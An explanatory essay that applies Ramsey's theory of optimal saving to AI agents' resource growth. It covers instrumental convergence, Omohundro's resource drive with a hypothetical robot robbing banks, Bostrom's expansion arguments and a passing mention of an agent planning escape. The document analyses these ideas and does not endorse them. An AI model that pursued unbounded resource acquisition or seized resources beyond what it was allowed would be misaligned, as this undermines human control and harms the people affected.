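# How discount rates, horizons and reinvestment set the pace of an agent's resource growth

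## The choice between using resources and reinvesting them

An agent that can use resources to get more resources has to divide what it holds between pursuing its goal and growing its resources. A farmer eats part of the harvest and sows the rest; a company pays dividends or builds another plant. Economists call this the problem of optimal saving. The theory dates to 1928, when the mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how much of its income a nation should save. The theory assumes only a goal, a stock of resources and a way to add to it, so it also covers artificial agents.

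Suppose an AI system has the single goal of calculating decimals of pi, and holds 100 units of money. It can buy computing time, which produces digits and is then used up, or it can build data centres and rent them out for a return of 10% a year. It might keep building data centres forever, build for fifty years and then devote everything to pi, or start on pi at once and never let its resources grow. All three plans are ways of pursuing the same goal, and the goal as stated does not specify which one to follow.

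### Why most goals seem to call for more resources

This choice bears on an argument about AI risk by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, including acquiring resources, unless someone explicitly counteracts them. All computation and physical action requires space, time, matter and free energy, and Omohundro wrote that "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources" (quoted in *Instrumental convergence*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment). *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It could use more computing power for its algorithms and more money for chess books and tutors. If nothing in its goal counts against breaking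 into computers or robbing banks, it could get them in those ways.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, because those aims would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Acquiring resources is one of his examples. He called it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a superintelligence without a competitive social world around it would stop at some modest level, with enough computers to run its mind and perhaps a virtual world. That supposition draws on the fact that people gather far more than their bodies need, much of it for status, mates, friends and influence.

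Bostrom thought an agent would have reason to keep acquiring resources, partly because of what mature technology could do with raw matter and energy: run the agent's mind faster and for longer, build backup systems and defences, and create whole simulated civilisations. Such projects could easily use up more than one planet. Expansion would also become easier. Once an agent can build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that reproduces itself, a single successful launch opens up a large part of the observable universe, provided it is uninhabited, so even small gains would justify expanding. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter to compute better plans for the planet or to fortify it, and Bostrom thought it might well keep doing so indefinitely despite "steeply declining returns". But he added that an agent that must use a lot of its present stock to acquire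 resources, or to turn them into something useful, may often find it not worthwhile to invest any.

According to Arbital, an agent's goal implies using every available joule if, for any plan, there is a better plan that uses one more joule. Even goals that look modest can meet this condition. For example, an agent that wants a button to stay pressed might raise the probability of that from 0.999 to 0.9999 by using another star's energy to guard it. An agent with a bounded task and a penalty on side effects would not meet the condition, and according to Arbital it would probably gather only the minimum its task requires.

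### Diminishing returns, and what reinvestment does to them

The test is only whether one more joule helps, however slightly. Some people who take AI risk seriously object that each further unit helps less than the one before, so the agent should soon find better things to do than acquire more. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, an undated talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon reported an argument that most AI systems one could design have sharply diminishing returns to resources. On this view, Omohundro's resource drive is general but "sublinear", and weaker than one might have expected. Her example is an agent that values copies of a particular genome, up to a maximum of n. If n is small, a trillionth of the universe is enough, and the agent prefers that trillionth for certain to a 10% chance of everything. But if n is about as many copies as the universe could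 hold, the agent prefers the 10% chance.

Salamon's agent chooses between gambles without considering time. The objection is somewhat weaker over time, because it counts only what a unit contributes to the goal when the agent spends it. The agent can also invest a unit in growth and get several units back later. An agent that has little use for a 101st unit today may still have a use for what that unit will have become in thirty years. Under the "resource balance principle" in Omohundro's 2013 post, a system should shift resources between its subsystems until a little more would contribute equally in each. The same rule applies to saving, where the agent divides resources between dates, with the complication that resources multiply from one date to the next.

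But growth takes resources away from immediate use, and informal statements of the convergence claim tend to omit this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out what one can prove in general. If an agent gains extra options, and its old ones require no more resources than before and keep their value, the best result it can expect will not get worse. In practice, acquiring resources takes time, alters the surroundings and may provoke a response. Reinvestment can never fully meet the condition that old options require no more resources, because a unit invested in data centres today cannot also be used to compute digits today.

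*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent in a universe of separate regions, where its actions use up resources and may produce new ones. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action that uses some resources but causes no permanent loss, such as building solar panels that eventually generate more energy than they took to make. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the agent does not care about the state of a region, and its main plan leaves the necessary resources idle, then adding a cheap lunch in that region never lowers the value of the outcome. But value in the model depends only on the final state, so it doesn't matter how long the panels take to return the energy used to make them. The delay would matter to an agent that wants digits of pi this year as well as next.

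### Stock, consumption and doubling time

A few terms make the trade-off exact. The *resource stock*, K, is everything the agent holds that it can spend on its goal or use to acquire more, such as energy, machines, computing power or money. *Consumption*, c, is the amount it uses up on the final goal per unit of time; for an AI system the word implies no enjoyment. The *rate of return*, r, is the extra resources gained per year from each unit reinvested, after wear and loss. The stock then changes at the rate

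dK/dt = rK − c.

Suppose an agent again starts with 100 units and earns a return of 10% a year. If it consumes 10 units a year, returns exactly replace what it uses, and the stock stays at 100. If it consumes 15 a year, the stock runs out after eleven years. If it consumes nothing, the stock reaches 200 after 6.9 years, about 14,800 after fifty and about 2.2 million after a century. The growth accelerates because returns go back into the stock and earn returns of their own, a process called *compounding*.

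Under continuous compounding, a stock's *doubling time* is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by its growth rate. A stock of any size that grows at 10% a year doubles every 6.9 years, or every 7.3 years if the returns arrive once a year. At 1% the doubling time is 69 years, and at 100% it is a little over eight months. Consumption slows growth but does not necessarily stop it. If an agent earns a 10% return and uses 4% of its stock each year, the stock still grows at 6% and doubles every eleven and a half years.

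After a century, the agent that consumed nothing has 22,000 times the resources it started with but has computed no digits of pi. Arbital makes the related point that an imagined paperclip maximiser does not need to value resources for their own sake. Doing so might even hinder it, since it could lead the agent to keep matter that it ought to turn into paperclips.

### What an extra unit is worth, and when

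An agent's goal determines how fast value rises with consumption. Under *logarithmic returns*, each doubling of the resources spent adds the same amount of value, so going from 1 unit to 2 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The value of one extra unit is proportional to 1/c, where c is current consumption, so an extra unit is worth a thousandth as much to an agent that consumes 1,000 units a year as to one that consumes one. Going from one unit to a trillion takes about forty doublings. The first requires one more unit and the last requires half a trillion more, but both add the same value. The value of an extra unit therefore falls steeply as consumption grows but never reaches zero.

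*Curvature*, θ, describes how quickly returns diminish. The value of an extra unit is proportional to c raised to the power −θ, where c is consumption. With θ = 1, returns are logarithmic, and doubling consumption halves the value of the next unit. With θ = 2, doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter. With θ = 0, returns don't diminish, so every extra unit is worth the same.

*Satiation* is a level of consumption beyond which more adds nothing to the goal. Salamon's genome-copier reaches it at n copies. Designing an agent that satiates is harder than it looks. Bostrom considered an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips, makes them, and then keeps acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it has the right number and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less than the last, but if the agent has nothing better to do, even a tiny gain is enough reason to continue.

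Two discount rates are easy to confuse. The *utility discount rate*, ρ, is the yearly rate at which the agent gives less weight to achieving its goal later, solely because of the delay. At 2% a year, the weight halves every 35 years. The *resource discount rate* is the yearly rate at which a unit of resources loses value to the agent with delay, and it reflects both any impatience and the agent's being richer later. If an agent with ρ = 0 and logarithmic returns will double its consumption over the next ten years, an extra unit in ten years will be worth half as much to it as an extra unit now. Its resource discount rate is therefore 6.9% a year, even though it is perfectly patient.

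Reinforcement learning researchers, who train agents by reward, usually write impatience as a *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward delayed by 69 steps counts about half as much as an immediate one. This delay is about ten weeks if a step is a day, and 69 years if a step is a year.

A *horizon* is a date after which outcomes no longer count for the agent, so any stock left then is worthless to it. The *hazard rate*, λ, is the probability per year of an event, such as shutdown or seizure, that ends the agent's ability to benefit. At a constant rate of 2% a year, the agent has a 37% chance of avoiding such an event for fifty years.

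At a return r of 10%, compounded continuously, one unit held back now becomes two in 6.9 years. Whether the two are worth more than the one depends on how much the agent will be consuming by then, how quickly extra units lose value as consumption rises (θ), and how heavily the agent discounts for delay (ρ). Under the Ramsey rule, which combines these factors, optimal consumption grows at the rate (r − ρ)/θ.

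### How much, how fast, and whether it can

People arguing about resource-hungry AI often conflate how much an agent ultimately wants, how fast it tries to get it, and whether it can. Almost any combination of these is possible. An agent may want as many digits of pi as the universe could hold, but be so impatient that it spends all its resources this month. Another may want only a million digits, but need them by Friday and so seize every computer within reach. A patient agent with vast aims won't grow its resources if it has no profitable way to invest them.

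Omohundro wrote in 2013 that systems will prefer to acquire resources sooner, because they can then use them for longer and because moving first keeps others from using them. These reasons favor starting early, but they don't determine how much of its current resources an agent should reinvest instead of using.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims: that certain things would help with most goals, that agents will pursue those things, and, much more strongly, that agents will pursue them to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He notes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. This is consistent with the theory of saving. An agent that refuses to rob banks has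 fewer ways to invest, and probably a lower r, but it still has to decide how much of its income to reinvest.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. He also shows that it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals, which limits the claim's predictive value. He argues that the claim has more predictive value for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

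What the system with 100 units will do therefore depends partly on its *goal*, including whether digits count year by year or only as a final total, and how fast their value tails off. It also depends on the *horizon*, since the system may or may not have to hand in its digits on a fixed date. The *discount rate* matters too. Salamon mentions a design that gives so much weight to the next second's reward that it never plans an escape lasting several seconds, and Bostrom lists a very high discount rate among the reasons why even an unrivalled superintelligence might leave a technology undeveloped. The *productivity* of reinvestment may fall below 10% once the best sites for data centres are taken. Finally, there may be *rivals*. Bostrom points out that an agent that starts after competitors have secured the accessible cosmic resources may have nothing left to colonise, however patient it is.

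## Why logarithmic returns can still lead to exponential growth

Although logarithmic returns diminish steeply, an agent that has them keeps growing at a constant percentage rate forever in the standard model of saving, provided that the return on reinvestment exceeds its utility discount rate.

### The model and its history

The agent starts with a stock K₀ and has no final date and no rivals. Each unit it reinvests earns the return r, however large the stock becomes, so the stock changes at the rate dK/dt = rK − c. The agent gains value at the rate ln c, the natural logarithm of its consumption, and gives value that lies t years away the weight e^(−ρt). It chooses the plan of consumption with the largest weighted total:

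maximise ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) ln c(t) dt.

The integral adds up the weighted value of every moment from now on. Because ln c is negative when c is below one unit a year, some plans have negative totals, but only the differences between plans matter.

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, studied this kind of problem for a nation. He assumed that the nation would last forever with unchanging motives, that enjoyments at different dates could be added together, and that no misfortune would destroy its savings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, the aim was to maximise the total lifetime well-being of everyone alive or yet to be born. Ramsey did not discount later enjoyments in the main part of his paper, but in the second part he introduced a constant utility discount rate and a constant rate of interest. This second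 version matches the model above, except that his nation also earns wages.

Ramsey's paper had little effect for about three decades, according to *The Ramsey model* (Groth, 2014). David Cass and Tjalling Koopmans each published a modern version in 1965. Koopmans knew Ramsey's work well when he wrote *On the Concept of Optimal Economic Growth*, and in the conference volume *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* he called his study "similar in purpose" to Ramsey's. *Optimum Savings and Optimal Growth*, by Spear and Young, quotes an interview in which Cass recalled that he found out about Ramsey only after writing the first chapter of his thesis, and was a bit embarrassed about it. Spear and Young also doubt that Cass and Koopmans worked independently, since ideas probably passed between them through Cass's adviser, Hirofumi Uzawa.

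Cass and Koopmans assumed that each further machine adds less to output than the one before. A simpler variant, the AK model, has a constant return because output is a fixed number A times the stock K. Econ-ARK's *The Rebelo AK Growth Model*, a set of teaching notes from Johns Hopkins University, attributes the model to a 1991 paper by Rebelo. Groth (2016), in *AK and reduced-form AK models. Consumption taxation. Distributive politics*, imagines a "fully automatized economy" where production no longer requires labour. The return r is then A minus the rate at which machines wear out. Groth calls the model a thought experiment and an extreme "knife-edge" case, because it depends on returns never diminishing. Econ-ARK point out that the model is essentially the saving problem of one person who lives forever, foresees everything and has no wages. The agent here is in a similar situation.

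### One unit now, or more than one later

Suppose the agent plans to consume 2 units this year but is considering investing a hundredth of a unit instead and consuming the proceeds next year. Its stock after that would be the same either way, so the change affects only these two years.

An extra unit is worth 1/c to an agent consuming c units, so an agent consuming 2 units this year loses 0.01/2 = 0.005 in value by giving up 0.01 units. If it invests them at a return of 10%, it gets back 0.011 units next year. If it was also going to consume 2 units next year, the extra 0.011 is worth 0.0055, or about 0.0054 after a year's discounting at 2%. That is more than 0.005, so the agent should invest. If it was going to consume 2.4 units next year, the 0.011 is worth only about 0.0045 after discounting, and the agent would do better to move consumption from next year to this year.

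On the best plan neither move helps. The value lost this year must equal the discounted value gained next year:

1/c₀ = [(1 + r)/(1 + ρ)] × 1/c₁, so c₁/c₀ = (1 + r)/(1 + ρ).

With the numbers above, c₁ is 2 × 1.10/1.02, or about 2.16, so consumption grows by 7.8% a year. Angeletos (2013), in *The Neoclassical Growth Model*, derives the same condition year by year and shows that as the steps shrink towards continuous time, the growth rate of consumption approaches r − ρ, here 8%.

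For other goals, an extra unit is worth c^(−θ), and the same comparison gives (c₁/c₀)^θ = (1 + r)/(1 + ρ). In continuous time, the argument runs as follows. An invested unit multiplies at the rate r while the weight on its eventual use falls at the rate ρ, so waiting gains r − ρ a year. The loss from waiting is that a richer agent gets less from each unit. If consumption grows at the rate g, the value of an extra unit falls at θ times g. The two balance when θg = r − ρ, which gives the Ramsey rule:

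g = (r − ρ)/θ.

Ramsey made this comparison himself, weighing the benefit of consuming a little more now against the benefit of postponing that consumption for an instant while it earned interest. Economists often call the result the Keynes-Ramsey rule. According to Econ-ARK's *The Ramsey/Cass-Koopmans (RCK) Model*, the name comes from an explanation that Ramsey credited to John Maynard Keynes. But in the 1928 paper, Keynes's reasoning supports a different result, a formula for how much to save when the agent doesn't discount, and Ramsey warned that it fails when the agent does.

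Angeletos notes that the sign of growth depends only on whether the return r exceeds the discount rate ρ. Consumption rises if r exceeds ρ, with curvature affecting only the speed, and stays level if the two are equal. If r is below ρ, the agent gradually uses up what it has. Ramsey described a community in that position running down its capital and then borrowing for as long as anyone would lend, until it could barely stay alive.

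### How much to spend at the start

The Ramsey rule gives the growth rate of consumption but not its starting level, which depends on what the agent can afford. To consume one unit in t years, it must set aside e^(−rt) units now, since that amount grows into one unit by then. If consumption starts at c₀ and grows at r − ρ, the whole plan costs

∫₀^∞ c₀ e^((r−ρ)t) e^(−rt) dt = c₀ ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) dt = c₀/ρ.

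The best plan uses the whole stock, so c₀/ρ = K₀. The agent faces the same problem at every later date with whatever stock it then has, so at all times

c = ρK, and K grows at the rate r − ρ.

Starting with 100 units, a 10% return and ρ = 2%, the agent earns 10 units in its first year, consumes 2 and reinvests 8. Its stock doubles every 8.7 years. After fifty years it holds about 5,500 units and consumes 109 a year, and after a century it holds about 298,000 and consumes almost 6,000 a year. An agent that consumed nothing would have about seven times as much by then.

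Groth (2016) works out what happens if consumption grows at the right rate from the wrong level. If this agent starts at 3 units a year instead of 2 and raises its consumption by 8% a year, it runs out after 55 years. If it starts at 1 unit, it never runs out, but it also never uses the equivalent of half its original stock, which compounds at the full 10%. Economists exclude such waste with a *transversality condition*, which requires the value today of the stock held in the very distant future to shrink to zero.

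Reinvesting 80% of income may look extreme, as optimal saving rates often do. Ramsey calculated that under his rule, which does not discount the future, a family with an income of £500 should save about £300. He admitted this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

An agent gains a lot by reinvesting most of its returns. Suppose the agent with 100 units instead consumes all its returns, 10 units a year, and never grows. For about twenty years it consumes more than an agent that starts at 2 units a year and reinvests the rest, but after that it consumes less. Over the whole future, discounted at 2% a year, it would need about eleven times the starting stock to do as well as the agent that reinvests.

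This goal is artificial in one respect. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the agent treats even a short spell without consumption as infinitely bad. For a system that gets no value from a year without digits of pi, ln(1 + c) would fit better, since it is zero when consumption is zero. The change makes little difference here, because although the agent starts by consuming 1.2 units a year instead of 2, its consumption again grows at close to 8% once it is well above one unit.

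### Why diminishing returns do not stop the growth

With a stock of 100 units, the agent consumes 2 when it could consume 10 without shrinking its stock. With 200 units, it consumes 4 when it could consume 20. It gives up twice as many units, but under logarithmic returns the sacrifice is the same, because in both cases it consumes a fifth of what it could. The benefit is also the same, because reinvesting the same share of income raises its later stock and consumption by the same percentage. So if reinvesting 80% of income is worthwhile at 100 units, it is also worthwhile at any larger stock.

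Each doubling of consumption requires twice as many extra units as the last, but the agent has twice as many to work with, so each doubling takes the same time. Going from 1 unit a year to 2 takes 8.7 years, and so does going from half a trillion to a trillion. Going from one unit to a trillion takes forty doublings, or about 350 years.

Meanwhile, value rises linearly because it is the logarithm of consumption. Consumption grows as e^((r−ρ)t), so value rises by r − ρ each year, here 0.08. Over the first century, consumption rises nearly three-thousandfold, while value per year goes from about 0.7 to 8.7. The agent seems insatiable if we look only at its resources, even though the value it gets from them grows slowly and steadily.

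If the agent saves a unit instead of consuming it, that unit grows by 10% a year. Consumption is growing at 8%, so the value of each extra unit falls by 8% a year. The remaining 2% gain exactly offsets the agent's impatience.

Even so, the fact that more resources would help an agent does not always mean that the agent will grow. The result holds only if the return stays above ρ as the stock gets larger, and returns may fall below ρ well before the agent holds anything like a trillion units. In that case, growth stops because of falling productivity rather than the diminishing value of consumption.

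### Why a higher return leaves the spending share alone

The solution c = ρK does not depend on the return r. If the return doubles from 10% to 20%, an agent with ρ = 2% still consumes 2% of its stock each year. The stock then grows at 18% instead of 8%, so all the extra return goes into growth.

A higher return affects saving in two opposite ways. Each unit saved now yields more later, which is a reason to save more. But the agent will also be richer later for any given amount of saving, so it can consume more now. Under logarithmic returns, these effects cancel exactly.

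One can check this by working out what the agent gets if it always consumes some fixed share s of its stock. Its stock then grows at r − s, and the total weighted value is

ln(sK₀)/ρ + (r − s)/ρ².

A higher s raises the first term, because the agent consumes more at the start, and lowers the second, because the stock grows more slowly. The return r adds r/ρ² whatever s is, so it doesn't affect which share is best. Per unit of s, a slight increase gains 1/(ρs) and loses 1/ρ². These are equal when s = ρ, so that is the best share.

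Groth's general formula for consumption shows that the cancellation also holds when the return changes over time for reasons outside the agent's control. With a logarithmic goal, the share is ρ whatever the future path of returns, so the agent doesn't need to forecast them to decide how much to spend. Risk doesn't change the share either. Merton worked out consumption under uncertain returns in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection Under Uncertainty*, and the formula in *Merton's portfolio problem* reduces to ρ when θ is 1.

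The share of *income* that the agent reinvests does change with the return. Income is rK, so the agent reinvests 1 − ρ/r of it, which is 80% at a 10% return and 90% at 20%. An outsider who tracked only this share might conclude that the agent had become more patient, even though only its opportunities had improved.

### Goals with more or less curvature

For any constant curvature θ, the same two steps (the Ramsey rule, then the budget) give the share of the stock that the agent consumes each year:

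c/K = [ρ + (θ − 1)r]/θ.

Groth (2014) derives the formula for a household that also earns wages, and it takes this form when there are no wages and the household's size is constant. The share is simply the return minus the growth rate. With r = 10%, ρ = 2% and a starting stock of 100 units, the results are:

| Curvature θ | Share of stock consumed per year | Growth per year | Doubling time | Stock after a century |
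|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 8.9% | 7.8 years | about 725,000 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 2% | 8% | 8.7 years | about 298,000 |
| 2 | 6% | 4% | 17 years | about 5,500 |
| 4 | 8% | 2% | 35 years | about 740 |
| 10 | 9.2% | 0.8% | 87 years | about 220 |

Greater curvature makes growth much slower. After a century, an agent with θ = 4 has about a four-hundredth of the logarithmic agent's resources, although both are equally patient and have the same opportunities. It knows it will be richer later and will then get very little from each extra unit, so it consumes more now. Still, the resources of every agent in the table grow exponentially.

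When θ is not 1, the return affects the share consumed. If the return doubles to 20%, the agent with θ = 2 raises its consumption from 6% of the stock to 11%, because the prospect of being richer raises consumption more than the better return on saving lowers it. When θ is below 1, the second effect is larger, so the agent consumes a smaller share.

If θ is low enough, the formula breaks down. It gives a positive share only when

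ρ > (1 − θ)r.

A best plan exists only if ρ exceeds (1 − θ)r. Econ-ARK gives an equivalent condition, that the growth rate from the Ramsey rule must be below the return. With r = 10% and ρ = 2%, the condition fails when θ is 0.8 or less. At θ = 0.5, consumption under the rule would grow at 16% a year, which a stock earning 10% cannot support forever.

An agent with θ = 0.5 gets value in proportion to the square root of consumption, so a stock four times as large doubles the value of any plan. If the agent waits before starting a plan, its stock grows at 10% a year, so the plan's value grows at 5%. Discounting at 2% a year leaves a gain of 3% for every year of waiting. Delaying any plan by 23 years therefore doubles its value, and delaying it by 46 years quadruples it. Since a longer delay is always better, no plan is best, and the theory doesn't determine what the agent should do.

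A logarithmic agent has a best plan as long as its discount rate ρ is above zero, however slightly. At ρ = 0.1%, that plan is to consume a thousandth of its stock each year and reinvest the rest.

### A ceiling on value does not bring restraint by itself

The agent keeps growing even when its value has an upper limit, as it does when θ is above 1. The endless growth therefore doesn't depend on logarithmic value being unlimited. A ceiling on value is also less of a safeguard than it might seem, because the agent still grows when it has almost nothing left to gain.

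With θ = 2, one can write value as −1/c, which rises towards zero as consumption grows but never reaches it. Each doubling of consumption halves the remaining gap. The agent in the table starts with 6 units a year, so its gap is one sixth. A century later it consumes about 330 units and the gap is 0.003. Further growth can then add very little value, yet the agent still reinvests 40% of its income. The value it gives up by reinvesting has also shrunk, because consuming somewhat less now makes almost no difference to it. Its decision depends only on the ratio between the value it gives up and the value it gains, and this ratio is the same at every scale.

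Ramsey assumed that economic causes alone could never provide more than a certain finite rate of enjoyment, and he called the highest obtainable rate "Bliss". He distinguished communities that can reach Bliss with a finite amount of capital from those that can only approach it forever. This distinction matters more for an agent's growth than the existence of a ceiling, because only the first kind of community eventually stops saving.

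Between these cases are goals whose curvature rises with consumption. The Ramsey rule still holds at each moment if one uses the curvature at the current level of consumption, as Groth (2014) shows. Consider *exponential utility*, in which value is −e^(−ac) for some positive number a. Here each fixed addition to consumption, not each doubling, reduces the value of the next unit by the same proportion. Curvature is then ac, so an agent that consumes twice as much has twice the curvature. Putting this into the Ramsey rule gives

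dc/dt = (r − ρ)/a.

Consumption rises by a fixed amount each year, so growth is linear. If each extra unit of yearly consumption is worth half as much as the one before, the agent takes 8.7 years to add each unit. Starting with 100 units, it earns 10 in the first year, consumes about 8.8 of them and reinvests the other 1.2.

Under strict satiation at a consumption level c*, the agent in this model has no use for a stock larger than c*/r, where r is its annual return, because that stock provides c* every year forever. Suppose returns to consumption are logarithmic up to 20 units a year and zero beyond, so that the agent needs 200 units at a 10% return. Starting with 100, its best plan is to consume about 4.4 units in the first year, raise this by 8% a year, and stop growing after about nineteen years.

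The paths of these agents diverge widely, although each starts with 100 units, earns 10% and discounts at 2%:

| Goal | Stock after 25 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, no ceiling | 740 | 298,000 | 890 million |
| θ = 2, ceiling never reached | 270 | 5,500 | 298,000 |
| Exponential utility, ceiling never reached | 130 | 215 | 330 |
| Logarithmic up to 20 units a year, then flat | 200 | 200 | 200 |

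The middle two goals both have ceilings that their agents can never reach, but after two centuries one agent has about nine hundred times the resources of the other. This is because the two goals' curvature differs at high consumption. Growth remains exponential if curvature settles at a constant, but becomes linear if curvature keeps rising in proportion to consumption. Growth can stop while r is still above ρ only if the value of an extra unit reaches zero at some finite level of consumption.

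It is often hard to tell which of these describes a given goal. Take Arbital's agent that wants a button to stay pressed and uses the energy of further stars to guard it. Its probability of success cannot exceed 1, but its growth still depends on how quickly extra energy reduces the chance of failure. If each doubling of the energy it uses per year halves the remaining chance of failure, then θ = 2, and with the same return and discount rate the agent expands at 4% a year. If instead each further star cuts the chance of failure tenfold, the agent has exponential utility and adds about one star every 29 years. The stated goal is the same in both cases, and the designer may not know how well guarding works.

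The same applies to Bostrom's agent that makes its 32 paperclips and then keeps checking them. It gains nothing from a 33rd paperclip, but it can always become more confident that it has the right number, so its growth depends on how fast further checks reduce its doubt. To stop it, a designer would have to make the value of further checking fall to exactly zero.

Even true satiation restrains an agent only if the satiation level is low compared with what the agent could acquire. With a cap of 20 trillion units a year instead of 20, the agent above would start at almost exactly 2 units a year, like the agent with no cap, and grow at 8% for about 370 years before stopping. If its maximum were close to what the universe could hold, Salamon's genome-copier would likewise behave for most of its history as though it had no limit.

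Diminishing returns generally don't give us reason to hope that an agent will stop seeking more resources. Moderate, constant curvature slows growth, sometimes by a lot. But if reinvestment is profitable and the horizon is endless, resources still grow exponentially unless the goal's curvature rises without limit or the goal satiates at a modest level.

### What a later unit of resources is worth

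The Ramsey rule also gives the resource discount rate. The weight on a unit consumed later falls at the rate ρ. If consumption grows at the rate g, the value of an extra unit also falls, at the rate θg. Together they give

resource discount rate = ρ + θg.

On the optimal path, g = (r − ρ)/θ, so ρ + θg = r. With r at 10% and ρ at 2%, the sum for the logarithmic agent (θ = 1) is 2% + 8% = 10%. With θ = 2 it is 2% + 2 × 4%, and with θ = 4 it is 2% + 4 × 2%, both also 10%. *Neoclassical Growth*, an online teaching text, gives the Ramsey rule in this form, with the discount rate and the curvature term on one side and the return on the other.

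An agent off the optimal path should reinvest more if the return exceeds its resource discount rate, and spend more now if the return is lower. An agent that consumes all its income has no growth, so its resource discount rate is only ρ, or 2%. Each unit it reinvests earns 10%, far more than it needs to make up for the delay, so it should reinvest more. If a logarithmic agent reinvested so much that its consumption would grow at 15% a year, its resource discount rate would be 17%, above the 10% return, so it should spend more now.

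Ramsey carefully distinguished the discount rate on money from the discount rate on utility. Someone who can borrow and lend at the rate r must value an extra £1 now and an extra £(1 + r) in a year equally, since they can exchange one for the other. Parker (2010), in *Optimizing the Saving Decision in a Growth Model*, illustrates this with $100 today and $110 next year at 10% interest. Either payment lets the recipient consume $100 now or $110 in a year, so the two are worth the same however patient the recipient is. Utility is different because nobody can lend it. To isolate impatience, Parker imagines a free holiday in Hawaii that the winner can take in any year but cannot sell. He suggests that most people would rather go this year than in ten years, all else being equal, and interest rates can't explain that preference.

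So an agent's trades in resources may reveal almost nothing about its patience. Suppose two logarithmic agents both earn 10% a year, one with a discount rate ρ of 2% and the other with 9%. Each is indifferent at the margin between one unit now and e^0.1, or about 1.105, units in a year. But the patient agent doubles its resources every 8.7 years, while the other takes 69 years. If they start with equal resources, the patient agent has about 1,100 times as much after a century.

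## Finite horizons, single payoffs and endless postponement

The steady growth described in the previous section depends on the agent having an endless future and being at least slightly impatient. Either condition can fail, since many tasks have deadlines and a designer may build an agent with no impatience. Depending on which one fails and how results count toward the goal, the agent's resources may shrink from the first day, grow for decades and then stop growing, or grow forever without being used.

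### A fixed end date

Suppose the agent still has logarithmic returns, but nothing counts after T years, and until then it does not discount (ρ = 0). By the Ramsey rule, its consumption then grows at the full rate of return r. A unit set aside for later grows at r too, so the agent can provide for every year by setting aside the same amount now. It divides its stock into T equal shares, spends one each year, and lets the rest grow in the meantime. At time t, with T − t years left,

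c = K/(T − t), and K grows at the rate r − 1/(T − t).

The stock therefore grows while more than 1/r years remain. It peaks at T − 1/r and then falls to zero at T.

With 100 units, a 10% return and a horizon of 100 years, the agent starts by consuming 1 unit a year. Its stock peaks in year 90 at about 81,000 units, 810 times what it started with. By then it consumes its whole income, about 8,100 units a year, and its consumption rises to 22,000 a year by the end. It does about 63% of its total consumption in the last ten years.

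If the horizon is eight years, the agent starts by consuming 12.5% of its stock a year and earns only 10%, so the stock shrinks from the first day. The agent is still perfectly patient, but it has too little time left for growing the stock to be worthwhile. Its consumption still rises by 10% a year, from 12.5 units to about 28.

| Horizon | Year in which the stock peaks | Peak as a multiple of the starting stock |
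|---|---|---|
| 8 years | at the start | 1 |
| 20 years | 10 | 1.4 |
| 50 years | 40 | 11 |
| 100 years | 90 | 810 |
| 200 years | 190 | 8.9 million |

This agent grows only if its horizon is longer than 1/r, the time an investment takes to return the amount invested if the agent does not reinvest the returns: fifty years at 2%, ten at 10% and one at 100%. Whether a deadline restrains an agent therefore depends on how fast its resources can multiply. With a deadline of one month, an agent that can grow at 10% a year would not grow at all, but one that can double its resources every day would grow for the first 28 days, to about 19 million times its starting stock.

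Impatience and curvature move the turning point somewhat. An agent with ρ = 2% starts running down its stock 11 years before the end instead of 10. Without discounting, the turning point comes about 14 years before the end if θ = 2, and about 7 years if θ = 0.5.

Ramsey worked out a similar case, in which a person lives for a known number of years and wants to leave a certain sum to heirs. If the sum is larger than the person's starting wealth and life is short, the person saves throughout. In a longer life, the person saves first and spends some of the savings later ("subsequently splashing"). Attanasio suggests in *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving* that the 1928 paper contained the essence of the life-cycle theory, which later economists used to explain how people save over a lifetime.

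A duty to leave something behind can restore growth even under a short horizon. If the agent with eight years must hand over 100 units at the end, it has to set aside about 45 of its initial 100 units, which will grow into the 100 it owes. It spreads the other 55 over the eight years, so it initially consumes about 6.9 units a year, less than its income. Its stock rises to about 108 units after four and a half years, then falls back to 100. With a century to go, the agent would need to set aside less than a hundredth of a unit at the start to meet the same duty.

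### All-or-nothing reinvestment

The agent above can consume its stock directly, as people spend money or eat grain. Other resources only yield a flow of output. A data centre, for example, can compute digits of pi or earn rent that pays for more data centres, but the building cannot be turned into digits.

Suppose the agent owns data centres worth 100 units, which produce output worth 10% of that each year (r = 0.1), and it wants as many digits as possible by a fixed date T. Every digit counts equally (θ = 0). If the agent reinvests one unit of output at time t and spends the proceeds on digits from then on, it gets r(T − t) units' worth of digits instead of one. Reinvesting is therefore better exactly when more than 1/r years remain, which is 10 years here. The best plan is to reinvest everything until T − 1/r and spend all output on digits after that.

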